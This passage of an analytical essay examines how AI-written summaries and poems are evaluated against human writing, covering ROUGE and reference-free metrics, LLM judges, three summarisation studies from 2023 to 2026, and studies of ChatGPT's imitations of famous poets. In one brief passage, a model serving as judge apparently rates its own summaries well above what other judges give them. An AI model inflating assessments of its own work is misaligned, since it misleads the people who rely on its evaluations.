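| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 |

The paper describes the models' summaries as typically rated above the human ones. That holds for most comparisons, but the margins are small, and the human summaries beat GPT-4o's on coherence and relevance. The students also picked the best of the nine summaries for each document. They picked Claude's 17% of the time and a given human summary 9% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. With gaps this small, a metric that can't score anything above the reference misses little.

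The other remedy is to collect several references per item, so that a good summary has more chances to match one. A metric can then take the highest score or the average. Suppose the council story has a second reference, "Councillors voted down plans for a new stadium on Tuesday". The original paraphrase scores 0.5 against it, up from 0.29 against the first. The false sentence still beats the paraphrase under either method, though by a smaller margin than before. Its highest score is still 0.875, compared with 0.5 for the paraphrase, and its average is about 0.60, compared with 0.39.

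Fabbri and colleagues tried this with eleven references for each article, the original highlights and ten summaries written by crowd workers. Their rank correlations imply that ROUGE-1 put about 71% of pairs of systems in the same order as the experts did for relevance and about 62% for coherence, compared with 50% for guessing. For ROUGE-L, the figures were 62% and 54%.

*References Matter* tests whether a metric ranks systems the same way with different references. The researchers drew a random set of human references for each document, ranked the systems by their scores, repeated this 100 times and measured how well the rankings agreed. With one reference per document, as in most collections, two draws often gave different ROUGE rankings, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. When ROUGE used the highest score across references, it needed five to ten references on the *SummEval*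 articles to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. BERTScore compares words by numerical representations of their meaning in context, so a synonym can count as a near match. Averaging over references gave steadier rankings than taking the highest score.

Stable metrics can still be inaccurate. On GUMSum, the metrics had little or no correlation with the students' ratings, however many references they used. The four models were similar in quality, which made the test hard, so this result shouldn't count too heavily against the metrics. But anyone choosing between current systems faces roughly the same difficulty.

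Adding references doesn't guarantee that human writing will score well. Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, held out one human caption for each picture and scored it against the other people's captions, then scored a captioning program's output the same way. People averaged 46.7 on ROUGE-L and the program 53.0. On a video collection with ten captions per clip, people got 48.8 and the program 51.4. They warn against claiming "human parity" from such scores, since a program can pass the human score with mediocre captions.

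Their next test partly explains this. They searched for one sentence that would score well as the caption for every item in a collection. For one set of short videos, with up to 41 human captions each, using "A man is playing" for every video scored 59.7 on ROUGE-L, while the best real system scored 71.5. When an item has enough reference captions, at least one is likely to contain the most common words. A program that sticks to common phrasing benefits from this on every item, but a person who describes what is unusual about a particular video doesn't.

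### Scoring without a reference

Goyal and colleagues found in 2022 that the reference-free metrics they tried couldn't reliably evaluate GPT-3's summaries either, even though such metrics don't treat matching a reference as the best possible result.

In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth argue that the trouble is built in. A summarisation or translation model assigns a score to a possible output $y$ for a source $x$, and then searches for an output that scores highly. A reference-free metric $\mathcal{M}$ also assigns a score to $y$ given $x$. It is therefore a generation model itself, and its own favourite output,

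$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\ \mathcal{M}(x, y),$$

is perfect by definition. Anyone who optimises for the metric is trying to reproduce the model inside it.

The paper gives an example of a metric failing in translation. The German sentence "Doch er ist nicht krank, er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater" says that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover. "Kater" also means tomcat. A search for the translation that the metric Prism-src scores highest found one in which the man "has only one powerful cat", which scored well above the correct human translation.

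For summaries, Deutsch and colleagues tested QuestEval, which generates questions from the article and from the summary and checks how many of them the other text answers. They built summaries one sentence at a time, always adding the sentence that raised the QuestEval score most. These summaries beat every real system on QuestEval, but on one collection they were among the worst by ROUGE-2. Nearly all the real systems also outscored the human references on QuestEval, which they see as a bias against human text. QuestEval learned which questions matter from CNN/DM, a dataset the systems were also trained on, so it may well favour output like theirs.

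But the human references here were CNN/DM highlights, some from the same articles used in *SummEval*. Fabbri and colleagues' experts rated 14 of 17 systems (counting the first-three-sentences rule as one) above the references for consistency with the article, and 10 of 17 above them for relevance. A metric that ranks most systems above those references may therefore be right. The evidence that the optimised summaries were bad has the same weakness, since it comes from overlap with the same kind of highlights. The researchers say that human ratings would have been the ideal check but that they couldn't afford them. Their general argument and the hangover example still hold, since the mistake in that example is obvious without ratings. However, we don't know how biased QuestEval was against *good* human summaries.

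### The reference as an opponent

When raters or a language model choose between an output and the reference, an output that is better than the reference can win, so the reference no longer limits the score. The win rate still cannot exceed 100%, and good systems approach that limit quickly when the reference is weak.

The logistic function that turned score differences into probabilities for the Reddit reward model illustrates why. Suppose the reference has quality 0, model A has 4 and model B has 5. Raters would then prefer A to the reference in 98.2% of pairs and B to the reference in 99.3%. In direct comparisons, they would prefer B to A 73% of the time, which is a clear difference. A study would need only about 18 direct comparisons for that gap to reach conventional statistical significance, but over 700 comparisons per model if it compared each one with the reference instead. Real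 preferences don't all lie on one scale, but the compression of win rates near 100% doesn't depend much on the details.

Ziegler and colleagues had reported a similar result with the Reddit posts in 2019, when a one-point gap against the references hid a ten-point gap between their preference-trained model and the rule that copied the first three sentences.

Comparing systems against a stronger reference makes the differences between them visible again for a while. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares each system's answers to general requests with fixed answers from another language model, so the reference text isn't written by humans.

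### References and LLM judges

*References Matter* surveyed recent conference papers on summarisation and found that 79% still used ROUGE. Where researchers used LLM judges (language models that stand in for human raters), they gave the judges no reference in 66% of cases.

An LLM judge is a reference-free metric, so the argument of Deutsch and colleagues applies to it. Oliva and colleagues list signs of the problem described in that argument, including judges that favour long answers or text familiar to the underlying model. They also report that LLM judges agree with people better than older metrics do, though the agreement is still low to moderate and varies a lot between methods.

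Some judges still get a reference, but not always one written by a person. *Large Language Models are Diverse Role-Players for Summarization Evaluation* (2023) reused the CNN summaries that readers in Goyal and colleagues' study had marked as best or worst, and had a version of GPT-3 write new references for them. This removes the stray links, but an earlier GPT-3 wrote some of the summaries being judged, and a GPT-3 reference could favour those for their style alone. *References Matter* makes a similar point about model-written references, because models vary less than people do and have habits of their own.

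Two papers from August 2026 use human judgments of summaries, rather than human-written summaries, as the standard. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) tests panels of LLM judges on 700 summaries from *SummEval* and treats the average of three human ratings as the right answer for each. *Thomson* (2026) includes a 1,250-item test built from the annotations of Maynez and colleagues. For each item, a model receives a BBC article and a one-sentence summary and labels the summary as supported by the article or not. The label is correct if it matches the human annotation.

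Neither test penalises a summary for differing from a journalist's sentence. But both use summaries from systems built around 2020 or earlier, which often make crude mistakes, such as mentioning a dropped rifle twice in one sentence. A judge that catches these mistakes may still miss the errors in a fluent summary by a current model.

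## News and document summaries, 2023 to 2026: three comparisons with human writers, three results

Readers preferred GPT-3's news summaries in 2022, but they compared them only with other programs' summaries. Three later studies compared models' summaries with human ones and reached different results. In early 2023, Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers to summarize news articles and found the best model "on par" with them. Months later, *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) reported that raters preferred models' summaries in all five tasks tested. In June 2026, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reported that five much newer models all did worse than the human writers.

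| | Freelancers, 2023 | Found texts, 2023 | Dataset references, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | News articles | News, dialogue, program code | Novels, research papers, news, talks, EU law |
| Human text | Commissioned for the study | Mostly from websites | From published datasets, plus 120 commissioned summaries |
| Items people judged | 100 | 250 | 1,820 |
| Models | GPT-3 (Instruct Davinci) | GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5, Kimi-K2.5 |
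| Verdict | Even | Models preferred in every task | Human text preferred in 66% to 90% of comparisons |

Models surely didn't get worse at summarising in those three years, so the explanation has to lie in how the researchers made the comparisons.

### Copywriters, websites and officials

Zhang and colleagues first had crowd workers score ten models on 100 articles each from CNN/DM and XSum. They chose Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions, as the best. Instruction training mattered more than size. On the CNN/DM articles, the smallest GPT-3 with this training scored 4.02 out of 5 for coherence, while a GPT-3 500 times larger without it scored 2.65. The original references again did badly. Raters judged XSum's references faithful 37% of the time, against 97% for Instruct Davinci's summaries of the same articles.

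For a stronger human comparison, the researchers recruited six writers on Upwork who had written blog posts, product descriptions or introductions for web pages. They selected the writers by having candidates summarise five articles. The writers were paid $4 an article to write summaries of about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. Each summary took 12 to 15 minutes, so they earned $16 to $20 an hour. Crowd workers rated their summaries far above the original references.

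The researchers also matched the summaries' lengths. Because Instruct Davinci always exceeded word limits, they asked it for 25 words to get about 50. In the final comparison, the human summaries averaged 53.2 words and the model's averaged 52.0.

Pu and colleagues took their human summaries from existing text instead of having people write them for raters. They collected recent material the way earlier researchers had built the standard collections, so the "human-written" summaries of single news articles came from sites such as the Daily Mail's. For the task of summarising an English article in Chinese, they ran their English references through Google Translate and had a linguistics graduate student correct the result. One human summary they reproduce is three headlines joined by semicolons, starting with "Inside Sprawling Factory Fueling the Arsenal Of Ukraine's Defense". GPT-4's version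 gives the ammunition plant's name and the number of shells it makes a month. Readers would naturally prefer GPT-4's version, but that preference means as little as preferring a model's summary to CNN's bullet points.

Pu and colleagues still concluded that summarisation research is no longer meaningful when it proposes a new method and tests it on standard datasets, as about 70% of the 100 recent papers they reviewed did. Their results partly support this, because the large models also beat smaller systems that researchers had fine-tuned for each task, and that result doesn't depend on the human-written references. But they also call for human experts to write future references, which implies that the ones they used were poor.

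Liu and colleagues used the human summaries that came with five datasets. Three of these sets offer a much stronger comparison, because their writers knew the material and published under their own name or an institution's. For EU legislation, they used the official summaries in EurLexSum, which covers all 24 official EU languages according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025). For research papers, they used news reports for the general public, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had matched to the papers in *SciNews*. For conference talks, which average under seven minutes according to *What Is That Talk About?* (2025), they used the abstracts of the papers being presented.

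The other two datasets are less clearly human writing. One, *CNNSum* (Wei, Yan and colleagues, 2024), covers Chinese web novels. Commercial language models first wrote a synopsis of each chapter. Annotators then chose the important plot points, merged them and rewrote them in their own words, so they relied on the models for much of their knowledge of the novels.

The other dataset, DiverseSumm, gathers ten news articles on each of 245 events, and its references are questions and answers rather than summaries. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5-Turbo generate questions on which the articles differ and extract the answers, which people then checked. Liu and colleagues nevertheless list a human reference summary for this dataset and don't explain what their raters saw in its place. If they saw a list of questions and answers, it would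 have stood out among five ordinary summaries. DiverseSumm supplied 200 of the 1,820 items that people judged, so it can't have produced the overall result alone.

### New summaries written to the models' instructions

A smaller experiment in the 2026 paper's appendix best addresses these worries. Liu and colleagues recruited 81 crowd workers to write 120 new summaries, 24 for each dataset. The workers got the same detailed instructions as the models and had up to two hours per text. They could consult Wikipedia, books and papers to understand the material but could not use AI. Raters then scored the summaries on the same 1-to-5 scales. For each dataset, the table shows how far the human summaries scored above the average of the five models on the same 24 items.

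| Dataset | Informativeness: original | Informativeness: new | Faithfulness: original | Faithfulness: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | +0.40 | +0.45 | +0.34 | +0.38 |
| Research papers | +0.34 | +0.43 | +0.37 | +0.45 |
| Sets of news articles | +0.38 | +0.44 | +0.32 | +0.38 |
| Conference talks | +0.35 | +0.39 | +0.29 | +0.32 |
| EU law | +0.45 | +0.51 | +0.38 | +0.44 |

The new summaries did slightly better than the originals throughout. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had seen the original references in training, and that this had hidden part of the human advantage. That doesn't follow, because a model that had memorised the official summary of an EU directive would write a better summary whichever human text it was compared with. Increases of 0.03 to 0.09 on 24 texts are also too small to support much of a conclusion.

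In this experiment, ordinary people who had enough time and the same instructions as five leading models wrote summaries that raters found more informative and more accurate than the models' summaries. The 2020 Reddit study didn't include such a comparison. The result also means that the human advantage on the novels and the news articles doesn't depend on references that a model helped to make.

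The novel extracts run from about 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, which raises the question of whether workers could finish them in two hours. Assuming one Chinese character per token and a fast reading speed of 500 characters a minute, a worker could read 60,000 characters in that time, with none left for writing. Nearly half the extracts in the dataset are about that long or longer. Either the 24 extracts were mostly short ones or some workers summarised extracts they hadn't finished, and the paper doesn't report which. The raters had the same problem, since the guidelines required them to check every claim against the source and the longest extracts would have taken them more than four hours to read once.

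The researchers also varied the instructions they gave the models. On 120 items, when the models had detailed instructions, raters preferred the human text 71% of the time on informativeness and 68% on faithfulness. These figures fell to 66% and 65% when each model first listed the main claims and their evidence, and to 69% and 64% when it checked and revised its own draft. They rose to 75% and 74% when a one-sentence instruction replaced the detailed ones.

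### Raters with tastes of their own

To compare Instruct Davinci with the freelancers, Zhang and colleagues recruited five new raters through Upwork and had one of the summary writers serve as a sixth. Each rater saw the same 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary came from the model. They judged which was better overall and which contained more facts, and could call a tie.

In the model's summaries, 92% of the words also appeared in the article and the average copied stretch was 12.1 words long, compared with 81% and 2.07 words in the writers' summaries. In ten pairs that the researchers checked by hand, the writers often reworded the article or generalised from it and never copied a whole sentence, although nobody had told them to avoid copying. The researchers expected this freer style to fit more facts into 50 words, but raters found the human summary more informative only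 51.1% of the time.

Overall preference also split evenly, and the raters barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance, was 0.32 for the question about facts and 0.07 for overall preference. Raters may have seen no difference and picked more or less at random, or some may have consistently preferred the model's style and others the writers'. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, and in their January 2023 preprint they describe each rater as having a "varying and stable preference" for one side or the other.

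If that is right, "on par" is an average over people who disagree, and a different set of raters could have favored one side. But the example the paper discusses most is weak evidence for this. The rater who had also written summaries copied little in their own work but preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. The researchers find this gap between writing and judging intriguing, but over 100 pairs, a rater with no preference would land at least that far from 50% by chance about one time in five. Showing raters some of the pairs twice would have directly tested how stable their preferences were.

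Stable personal tastes would be a bigger problem for Pu and colleagues, who used two raters per task. The raters were graduate students, and the two on the code task were computer science students who knew the programming language Go. Each rater judged all 50 items in a task and compared every pair of summaries for each item. This produced 15 comparisons per news article from each rater, but only 100 judgments per task of any one model against the human text, all from the same two people. The raters' agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.558, where 0 is chance). But two students who both liked full, polished sentences could agree with each other and still not represent readers in general.

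Liu and colleagues, by contrast, screened their raters very strictly. Five experts with doctorates in relevant fields scored a set of trial items, and crowd workers qualified only if their scores on each quality correlated with the experts' at 0.65 or more. Of the 787 people who tried, 167 passed. Three of them judged each item, and the researchers later excluded anyone whose scores drifted too far from the others'. Alpha was between 0.70 and 0.84 for the separate qualities, but they report no figure for the overall rankings.

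Selecting raters this way removes careless ones, which matters when they have to check claims in a legal text, but it also removes people with different tastes. Because researchers selected the raters for sharing an expert's standards, the 2026 result is a reasonable measure of which summary is better by those standards but a poor guide to which one most readers would choose.

The five models also served as LLM judges in the 2026 study. When each model's verdicts on its own summaries were excluded, the judges preferred the human summaries in 70% to 95% of comparisons, even more often than people did. On faithfulness, the four judges other than Claude scored the human text 0.49 points above Claude's summaries, but the lead was only 0.26 with Claude's own scores included. For one judge in five to shift the average that much, Claude must have rated its own summaries more than a point higher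 than the others did.

### Whether overall judgments reward fluency

Liu and colleagues suggest that the 2023 studies favoured models because raters judged summaries holistically, giving a single verdict on the whole text. In their account, raters asked only which summary is better may reward smooth prose and overlook missing content, but they notice the omissions when asked about each quality separately.

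The separate scores in the 2026 study show the pattern the theory requires. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' summaries on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those by GPT-5.4 and Claude on coherence, which the guidelines define largely as readability. Most differences in conciseness were not significant.

However, the same raters also ranked the six summaries by overall quality, and the win rates of 66% to 90% come from those rankings. If a holistic verdict rewarded fluency at the expense of content, human text should have done noticeably worse overall than on content alone. It didn't. On the 120 items used to test different instructions, human text beat the models 71% of the time on informativeness, 68% on faithfulness, 49% on conciseness and 42% on coherence. A verdict that gave all four equal weight would probably have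 come out not far above 50%. The overall win rates in the main study start at 66%, so its raters seem to have ranked mostly on content. (The two sets of items differ in size, which makes this a rough comparison.)

The one remaining argument for the theory is that the rating procedure may have made raters care about content. They ranked the summaries overall only after scoring all four qualities, with instructions to verify each claim. Someone who simply reads two summaries and picks one might well judge them differently. The researchers could not test this because they had no second group that ranked the summaries without scoring them first.

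The 2023 studies also don't support the theory that people write richer but clumsier text. When Zhang and colleagues asked specifically about facts, they found no hidden human advantage. Their crowd workers had also scored separate qualities, and those scores run opposite to what the theory predicts. The freelancers scored higher than Instruct Davinci on coherence (4.39 against 4.26) but lower on relevance (4.26 against 4.40), and raters judged their summaries faithful 93% of the time, against 98% for the model's. These gaps are small, and the model's scores came from summaries without the length control.

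Pu and colleagues had annotators count factual errors separately to check whether fluency explained their result. GPT-4 also made fewer factual errors than the human writers.

### What counts as a hallucination

The annotators marked each sentence in the human and GPT-4 summaries that contained a hallucination, which in this study meant anything the source contradicted or didn't contain. They found 151 such sentences in the human summaries and 43 in GPT-4's. The paper also reports the percentage that were extrinsic, meaning they added something absent from the source. The rest were intrinsic, meaning they contradicted the source. The number of contradictions in the table is calculated from those percentages.

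| Task | Human: all | Human: conflicts with source | GPT-4: all | GPT-4: conflicts with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One news article | 13 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Several news articles | 62 | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| English article, Chinese summary | 15 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Dialogue | 15 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Program code | 46 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 151 | 44 | 43 | 26 |

So about 107 of the 151 human "hallucinations" were additions, and additions can be true, as Cao and colleagues had found. One human summarizer wrote that a death at Disneyland was the second of its kind in three months, while the article gives only "the last several months". The annotators counted that as an error, and it may be one, but the writer may have known the date of the earlier death.

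Even if every addition were true, GPT-4 would still have fewer errors than the human writers, 26 against 44. But its lead would be much smaller and would come almost entirely from the summaries of several articles and the dialogues, with the other three tasks about even. The counts also aren't adjusted for length, and a longer summary has more sentences that could contain errors.

Liu and colleagues object to checking against the source alone for this reason. They argue that people who add outside information usually do it deliberately, to give readers context, whereas models more often make it up. They therefore used four automatic fact-checkers, which split a summary into single claims and look for evidence both in the source and on the web. GPT-5.4 did the splitting and the checking for all four. The details vary, but the score is roughly

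$$\text{factuality} = \frac{\text{claims that the evidence supports}}{\text{claims in the summary}}$$

Suppose a summary makes ten claims and the source supports eight, for a score of 0.80. The writer then adds two true facts from elsewhere. The score falls to 8/12, or 0.67, under a method that checks claims only against the source, but rises to at least 10/12, or 0.83, under one that also uses web evidence.

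With outside evidence, human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than the models'. But the models' instructions for four of the five datasets prohibited adding anything that wasn't in the source, and only those for the research papers invited explanations of technical terms. The people who wrote the original references never saw these instructions. A model that followed the restriction could not earn credit that a human summary could earn for added information, and the faithfulness guidelines also allowed raters to accept claims that outside references supported.

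The researchers also ran the fact-checkers with the source as the only evidence. Human text still scored higher than the average model on the four datasets whose instructions forbade additions. Its lead was between 0.063 and 0.065 on each, which is surprisingly uniform for material ranging from web novels to EU law. Human text scored lower only on the research papers, with 0.689 against the models' average of 0.741. The journalists lost points there for explaining the science, but regained them when the fact-checkers used web evidence.

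The restriction therefore didn't create the human lead in the automatic checks. The definition of hallucination also can't explain most of the disagreement with Pu and colleagues, because even by their stricter definition, the human texts of 2026 were more accurate on four of the five datasets. The raters' faithfulness scores are less secure, because nobody collected scores based on the source alone.

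The errors at issue are often small. As a demonstration, Liu and colleagues gave their own paper to the five models and asked each for an abstract. They found eight mistakes in the models' abstracts. Claude wrote that the paper used eight linguistic measures instead of seven and named the wrong statistic for agreement between raters. GPT-5.4 wrote that Claude had come closest to the human summaries, when GPT-5.4 itself had. A casual reader would miss these. The researchers used the paper's published abstract as the human text and don't report checking it in the same way. In it, they write that human references are more reliable "particularly for claims involving reasoning or synthesis", but they don't break down their results by type of claim.

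### Short articles and long documents

Length helped the models on Reddit in 2020, but it probably didn't help the humans in 2026. In all five datasets, the human summaries were shorter relative to the source than the models' summaries, and raters still found them more informative. The cap of 1,024 tokens on each model's output could have lowered the models' ratings if it cut summaries off before the end. The guidelines include instructions for rating truncated summaries, but the paper doesn't report whether there were any.

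The length of the *source* looks much more important. Zhang and colleagues tested news articles, which have few main facts and which a program can summarize well by copying the right sentences. A summary of a novel or a legal act can much more easily leave out something essential. Huang and colleagues saw this in 2023 with sets of ten news articles. People judged about 96% of the sentences in GPT-4's summaries faithful, but the summaries covered only about 37% of the points on which the articles differed.

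Human summaries don't always win when there are several articles to summarise. Pu and colleagues also used sets of articles, and in that comparison the human summaries lost and contained 62 hallucinated sentences. A long source gives human writers room to do better than a model, but they have to write carefully to do so.

The clearest evidence on source length comes from the research papers in the 2026 study. Liu and colleagues divided the papers into three equal groups by length and compared the LLM judges' scores for the human text with the models' average scores.

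| Papers | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | +0.18 | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| Middle third | +0.29 | +0.35 | +0.05 |
| Longest third | +0.54 | +0.57 | +0.13 |

The human lead on informativeness tripled from the shortest papers to the longest, and the models' slight edge in coherence disappeared. Liu and colleagues suggest that models lose track of material in the middle of a long document. All three groups had the same kind of human writer, models, instructions and judges, whereas no two of the three studies match on all four. Longer papers may also differ in subject, and the scores come from models rather than people. Even a short research paper is usually much longer than a news story. If the trend continues at shorter lengths, the human lead would be small or absent for news articles, where Zhang and colleagues found an even split.

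## Poems in the style of famous poets, 2024

In November 2024, Porter and Machery reported in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* that American readers rated ChatGPT's imitations of famous poets above the poets' own work. Readers were also more likely to think a human had written the imitations than the real poems. The human-written poems were by the famous poets themselves, including Whitman and Plath, whereas the study that trained models on famous authors' books used paid imitators. Raters can check a summary against its article, but a poem has no source, so their judgment of it depends much more on taste and on what they expect a poem to be.

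### Two experiments with ten poets

The ten poets range from Geoffrey Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, a contemporary American, and include Shakespeare, Byron, Dickinson and T. S. Eliot. The researchers took five poems by each poet from an online database, avoiding the poet's most popular work. They then asked ChatGPT-3.5, already an old model, for short poems in the poet's style and kept the first five, regardless of quality.

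In the first experiment, each of 1,634 people recruited through Prolific got one poet at random, read the five real poems and the five imitations, and said which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time. Let $h$ be the share of real poems that readers called human and $a$ the share of imitations they called human. Half the poems were real, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{h + (1 - a)}{2} = 0.466 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a - h = 0.068$$

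Readers called the imitations human about 7 percentage points more often than the real poems. That isn't a large gap, but with 16,340 judgments it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Accuracy below chance also fits poorly with the word "indistinguishable" in the paper's title. Readers who saw no difference would have been right half the time. To do worse than that, they must have noticed some real difference between the two groups of poems and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. According to *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry* (Hedrih, 2025), the five poems that readers least often judged to be human-written were all by human poets.

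The second experiment asked 696 people to rate poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm, imagery, originality and wit. The researchers told one group that people had written the poems, told another that a machine had, and told a third nothing. The imitations scored higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. eWeek reports that people who thought a machine had written the poems judged them more harshly than people who thought a human had.

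These ratings cover only ten of the hundred poems, five by poets and five by ChatGPT, drawn at random. With 696 raters, the average scores for those ten poems should be fairly precise. But five poems are a small sample of English poetry since Chaucer, and if two or three of them were especially difficult, more raters wouldn't have corrected for that. The ratings on the 14 qualities also aren't 14 independent pieces of evidence, because someone who enjoys a poem will probably rate it higher on most of them.

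### Easier to read, better liked, taken for human

Porter and Machery offer one explanation for both results. People who seldom read poetry like the imitations because they are easier to understand. These readers also expect a machine to write worse than a poet, so they assume that humans wrote the poems they like. They enjoy the real poems less because those are more difficult, and they mistake the difficulty for a machine's incoherence.

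The evidence that the imitations were easier to understand comes mainly from readers' comments. When people explained their guesses about authorship, they wrote "doesn't make sense", or something close to it, more often about the human poems. But someone who has already decided that a machine wrote a poem might well use that phrase to justify the guess. The 14 rated qualities did not include clarity or difficulty.

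The idea that readers liked the imitations *because* they were easier is conjecture. The imitations differ from the real poems in other ways that a casual reader might enjoy. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, went through the whole collection for *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) and found that nearly all the imitations rhyme in simple patterns and keep a regular metre, while most of the real poems don't. Readers may just like rhyme, and the higher scores for rhythm fit that explanation at least as well as the researchers' own. Separating the two explanations would take poems that are either easy or rhymed but not both, such as plain free verse and difficult verse that rhymes.

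That liking a poem leads readers to think a human wrote it is also an inference, because one group of people rated the poems and another guessed who wrote them. The effect of the labels gives this inference some support, since readers who rate a poem lower when told a machine wrote it presumably expect less of machines.

### Two Czech tests of the explanation

In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) cut 16 Czech poems at a natural break and had GPT-4.5 write the next stanza, without selecting or editing the results. Their 126 participants, many of them students, each read 16 stanzas, some by the model and some by the original poets. They rated each stanza on five-point scales and guessed its author.

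Half the comparison used "modern" poems that had appeared in a Czech poetry magazine within the previous ten years, so archaic language like Chaucer's was not a concern for them. The other half used nonsense verse by three well-known Czech writers.

| | Modern poems | Nonsense verse |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses about the author | 40.2% | 51.4% |
| "Makes sense": model | 2.49 | 1.80 |
| "Makes sense": poet | 1.61 | 1.71 |
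| "Rhymes": model | 1.08 | 1.54 |
| "Rhymes": poet | 0.31 | 1.53 |

The pattern is roughly what Porter and Machery would predict. Readers were badly wrong about who wrote which stanzas when the model's made more sense to them than the poet's, and close to chance when the two made about equal sense. But the model also added rhyme to the modern poems, so rhyme and sense increased together, and we can't tell from the study which one misled readers. One of the modern poems, written in free verse, describes two old acquaintances meeting among tanks of glowing jellyfish, with a hint of a war memorial outside. GPT-4.5 continued it in rhyme, with the kind of romantic cliché in which time stops when two people's eyes meet.

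Readers saw only one stanza, which also put the poets at a disadvantage, because a stanza from the middle of a poem may depend on lines the reader never saw. A model asked for "another stanza" can write one that stands on its own.

Overall, readers liked the model's stanzas more than the human-written ones (2.0 against 1.4). The gap was wider between stanzas they *believed* a person had written (2.3) and those they believed a machine had written (1.0). Marklová and colleagues leave the direction of causation open. People may decide that a stanza is human because they like it, or they may like it less once they suspect a machine wrote it. The explanation requires the first to be at least partly true, but the ratings would be the same either way.

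A second experiment from Charles University, *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), directly tested the link between ease of reading and perceived authorship, though with ordinary texts such as blogs and fiction instead of poems. In the experiment, 254 people read pairs of short Czech passages, one by a human and one by GPT-4o, and said first which was easier to read and then which was human. Among people who got no feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times as high when they found the human passage easier to read. An increase that large in the odds would raise someone from 30% correct to 77%. People were evidently treating ease of reading as a sign of a human writer, although asking about ease just before authorship may have encouraged them to connect the two.

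Other participants were told after each answer whether they had been right. Their ratio was only 3.4, and they were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for participants without feedback. So the association between ease and human writing is at least partly a belief that people can unlearn. Participants without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most certain.

### Davis's objection

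Newspapers reported in 2024 that people preferred ChatGPT's verse to Shakespeare's. Davis replied that anyone impressed by this should download the poems and read them. He argues that the imitations are poor verse and that a preference for them is evidence about the readers. Some of the claims behind his argument are stronger than others.

The claim that the imitations are bad is well supported. Davis's view that the fifty poems contain hardly one original thought, metaphor or phrase is a matter of judgment, but his counts of their metre and rhyme schemes are easy to check. All but two of the 49 he analysed alternate stressed and unstressed syllables, and all but six use the same few rhyme schemes. Some lines are inept, such as the imitation Ginsberg's praise of art as a beacon of hope "that helps us to cope and to cope". Apart from Shakespeare's sonnet form, Davis sees almost no resemblance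 to the styles ChatGPT was supposed to imitate.

He left out the fiftieth poem because ChatGPT hadn't written it. The first Chaucer imitation is the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with some lines missing. One Dickinson imitation begins with a stanza of her "Hope is the thing with feathers", and one Byron imitation opens with his most famous line. A reader who recognised Chaucer's lines and called them human would have been marked wrong. These three poems can't explain the main result, though. Even if every reader had called them human, accuracy on the other 97 would have been about 48%, still below chance.

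Davis also says that the two groups are easy to tell apart. His rule is to call a poem machine-made if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. The rule is right about 88% of the time on both the imitations and the real poems. He devised it after seeing these poems, which makes it look more accurate than it is, and it gets all five of Shakespeare's own sonnets wrong. It was also right on 85% of an anthology of 702 poems, but those are all human, so that test shows only that the rule seldom mistakes a human poem for a machine's. Still, it's enough to show that the poems are not "indistinguishable", though these readers could not tell them apart. Davis thinks that people who first saw five examples of each kind would do very well. Feedback helped less than that in the Czech prose experiment, but those passages had no clue as obvious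 as a rhyme scheme.

His claim that the real poems are better is the hardest to establish. He calls it close to an objective truth and says one could state measurable criteria for it, such as richness and depth, but he doesn't state them. This omission matters little because Porter and Machery concede much of the point, writing that the human poems reward study in a way the imitations may not.

Davis recalls an experiment from the 1920s in which the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen unsigned poems. As George Orwell later described it, some of them sneered at Donne and Hopkins and praised sentimental verse that few people now remember. If mediocre human verse could beat Donne in a blind reading a century ago, a model doesn't have to be a good poet to beat Whitman in one. More recent evidence supports this. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*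 (2025) used 90 poems already sorted into good, medium and bad. The language model Claude 3 Opus, ranking them in batches of 15, came significantly closer to that sorting than non-expert human judges did.

The best reply is that critics don't have to agree with a finding about what general readers like. A publisher choosing verse for a calendar wants to know what people enjoy, and ratings from people who rarely read poems are the right evidence for that. Davis quotes figures from the 2024 study showing that 90.4% of participants read poetry a few times a year at most, and 66.8% weren't at all familiar with the poet they were given. He accepts the researchers' explanation and says that preferring the cheerful, shallow poem may be perfectly reasonable. He objects instead to the word "indistinguishable" and to the headlines.

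But the reply applies only to the claim about liking. Participants also rated the poems for profundity and overall quality. Their profundity scores reflect how profound the poems seemed on one reading to people who don't read much poetry, so they can't show that ChatGPT's poems are more profound than Eliot's.

### Is a canonical poem a fair opponent?

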